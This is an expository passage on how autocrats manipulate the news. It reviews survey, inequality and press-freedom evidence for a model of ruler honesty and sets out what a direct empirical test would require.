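Guriev and Treisman used survey data to look for people who do not realise their news is censored. From 2006 to 2017, the Gallup World Poll asked roughly 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries whether their media had a lot of freedom. Guriev and Treisman compared university graduates with everyone else in the same country and year, so both groups were judging the same press.

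Where the press was free, graduates and other people were equally likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. The gap grew as press freedom fell, and in the most censored countries graduates were almost 8 percentage points less likely to say so. Graduates in authoritarian countries also approved less of their leaders than other people did, even after allowing for income. In the most firmly established democracies, they approved about as much or slightly more. Graduates reported higher life satisfaction than other people in both kinds of country, so their lower approval was not simply a sign of general discontent.

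This is fairly good evidence that censorship misleads less educated people more. The 8 points are the difference between two groups, so they don't measure the share of people deceived, which also includes graduates who call a heavily censored press free. Education may also change what people want from a government, so a graduate might approve less than her neighbour even if she knew no more. And some people in a censored country may not tell an interviewer what they think. The true gap is larger if they are mostly graduates and smaller if they are mostly people without degrees.

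The gap matters for the theorems because they assume everybody knows how the news is slanted. In the earlier example with credulous citizens, a ruler lied more to the more diverse society once 15 percent took good news at face value. The poll doesn't give the share of people who do this, but it suggests that there are some in censored countries and that they are more often people without degrees.

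### Inequality and press freedom

None of these studies compares how much different rulers lie. For that, Molavi and Gitmez rely on a pattern across countries that Maria Petrova reported in 2008. She compared Freedom House's media freedom scores for 1994–2003 with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 1 if one person has it all. More unequal countries had freer media among autocracies but less free media among democracies.

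Molavi and Gitmez use inequality as a proxy for disagreement. They call the proxy imperfect, but note that other researchers have linked inequality to social conflict and a lack of social cohesion. They find the reversal among democracies reassuring because it suggests that the lack of working democratic institutions is essential to their explanation. But their model includes no courts, parties or elections, and it doesn't predict the reversal. Media capture by special interests, which Petrova has modelled, explains the reversal more naturally. Where wealth is more concentrated, the rich have more to protect and more money to buy coverage.

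We can infer little about the distribution of thresholds from the Gini coefficient. If the richest 1 percent of a country receive 20 percent of its income and the rest all earn the same amount, the coefficient is 0.19. It is also 0.19 in a country where half the people earn one amount and the other half earn a little over twice as much. If income shaped opinion, almost everyone in the first country would think alike, and the second would have two camps. In many countries, people's views of the ruler probably depend more on region, religion, age or whether the state employs them than on income.

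Inequality could also leave many people resentful, which may raise what people demand on average from a ruler before they support him. He would then have to be more honest even if they all agreed with one another.

The observed correlation between equal incomes and captive media among autocracies could arise even if diversity had no effect on rulers. Communist and formerly communist governments often kept incomes fairly equal and the press unfree, so a few such countries could produce much of the pattern. A government that hides bad news may also hide inequality, which would make countries with captive media look more equal than they are.

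Media freedom is a rough measure of manipulation. The Global Media Freedom Dataset covers 196 countries from 1948 to 2010. Molavi and Gitmez count 5,275 yearly observations of nondemocracies in it, and 84 percent of them are rated "Not Free". That category could easily include both a ruler whose station lies a fifth of the time and one whose station praises him every night.

Bowles and colleagues report a similar pattern in newer data. In V-Dem expert ratings since 2020, polarization is on average highest in electoral autocracies, which hold elections under unfair conditions. It is lower in closed autocracies, which allow no political competition, and in democracies. Electoral autocracies also tend to have freer media than closed ones, so the pattern is consistent with the theorem. But electoral competition and independent reporting can themselves divide people, and experts may find it easier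 to see division where an opposition can speak. The ratings also measure hostility between camps, not the dispersion in the theorems.

### Other reasons for a freer press

Oil revenue is one alternative explanation. Georgy Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argued in 2009 that a ruler needs independent reporting to find out whether his own officials are doing their jobs. As FREE Policy Briefs' *Censorship in Russia* summarises the argument, local bureaucrats have no incentive to perform without reliable independent monitoring. A ruler who lives off oil depends less on competent officials, so he loses less by silencing the press. If they are right, autocracies with little oil should have freer media, regardless of how much their citizens disagree.

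Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, in *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023), analysed nearly eight million newspaper articles from 59 countries. In their account, a ruler who could lose an election has to persuade people, so his newspapers admit some failures to make their praise believable. A ruler who faces no such risk has his newspapers praise him absurdly, to show citizens that he can make newspapers print anything.

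Both explanations are compatible with the theorem. A ruler who needs no public support gains nothing from the more honest news that a diverse society calls for. But the effect of diversity is hard to separate from that of elections, because countries with real electoral competition usually also have parties that give people something to disagree about. It is also hard to separate from the effect of higher education. In Guriev and Treisman's theory, a country with a large educated elite is harder to manipulate because the elite sees through the ruler and is expensive to buy off or censor. Education may well also make opinions more varied, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of knowledge to diversity.

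The internet could increase or reduce press freedom. *Social Media and Press Freedom*, a theoretical study of how an incumbent responds to social media, starts from the fact that a ruler could once tolerate small outlets because they reached few people. Now that opponents can spread those outlets' reports on social media, he may have more reason to act against the outlets. That would reduce press freedom even if citizens' opinions stayed the same.

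### What a direct test would need

Researchers would first need to know how often a ruler's media lie, which press freedom scores don't measure. They could list events that citizens can't easily see but researchers can later verify, such as a failed harvest or a bridge that opened on time, and check how state television covered each one. The share of failures presented as successes estimates σ0, and the share of successes reported as successes estimates σ1.

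Measuring how often a government's own reports are false requires both the reports and an independent record of what happened. The reports are available for at least one country. *Priming for War* (2025) studies more than 2.3 million news episodes from eight Russian television networks and a news agency between 2009 and 2019. An independent record is harder to get. Evidence of censorship would help less. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, describes signs that researchers can observe, such as deleted posts, blocked websites and lists of banned topics, but these show what a government hides, not how often its own reports are false.

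The researchers would also need the distribution of thresholds. Approval ratings don't reveal it, because half the public may approve of a ruler whether the society has many moderates or none. Researchers would have to ask each person how likely she thinks the ruler is to do well, and how likely that would have to be for her to support him. They would have to do this before the coverage they want to explain, because coverage changes opinions.

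People living under an autocrat may not answer such questions frankly. Researchers often give them a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their view of any one statement. But this method gives only group averages, and the test needs the whole distribution of views.

The comparison must also hold other factors constant, including the ruler's reputation and the most common threshold. Regional stations within one country might work, because they share a national government, its laws and its oil. Merging two broadcasting areas would be better, because it can change how dispersed a station's audience is without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers would have to check that the merged audience does not split into two camps, since the theorems make no prediction for that case. They should also compare stations at the same point in the electoral calendar,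 because Schulze and Zakharov found that modern autocrats target journalists before elections.

Such a test would need a lot of data. The table gives the number of events researchers would have to check in each society to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. The calculations use a prior of 0.4 and assume that events are independent.

| Societies compared | What differs | Rates | Events needed in each society |
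|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3,3) and Beta(2,2) | failures presented as successes | 25% and 22% | about 2,800 failures |
| 12(μ − 1/2)² and 80(μ − 1/2)⁴ | successes reported as successes | 50% and 63% | about 220 successes |
| Beta(2,3) and Beta(3,2) | failures presented as successes | 57% and 8% | about a dozen failures |

The last pair have the same spread but different averages. Detecting the effect of a more sceptical public would take a dozen failures, while detecting the effect of the more dispersed public in the top row would take thousands. So a small mistake in matching the averages of two societies could easily hide the effect of diversity or create a false one.

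A more distinctive prediction is that when a ruler's reputation improves, he hides more of his failures if his society is monolithic, but lets his stations report more of his successes if it is divided. The news therefore becomes more honest in the divided society. Oil revenue and electoral pressure don't obviously explain this difference. Researchers could look for it by comparing how state media in the two kinds of society changed after an event that raised a ruler's standing across the whole country, such as a sudden rise in the price of its main export.
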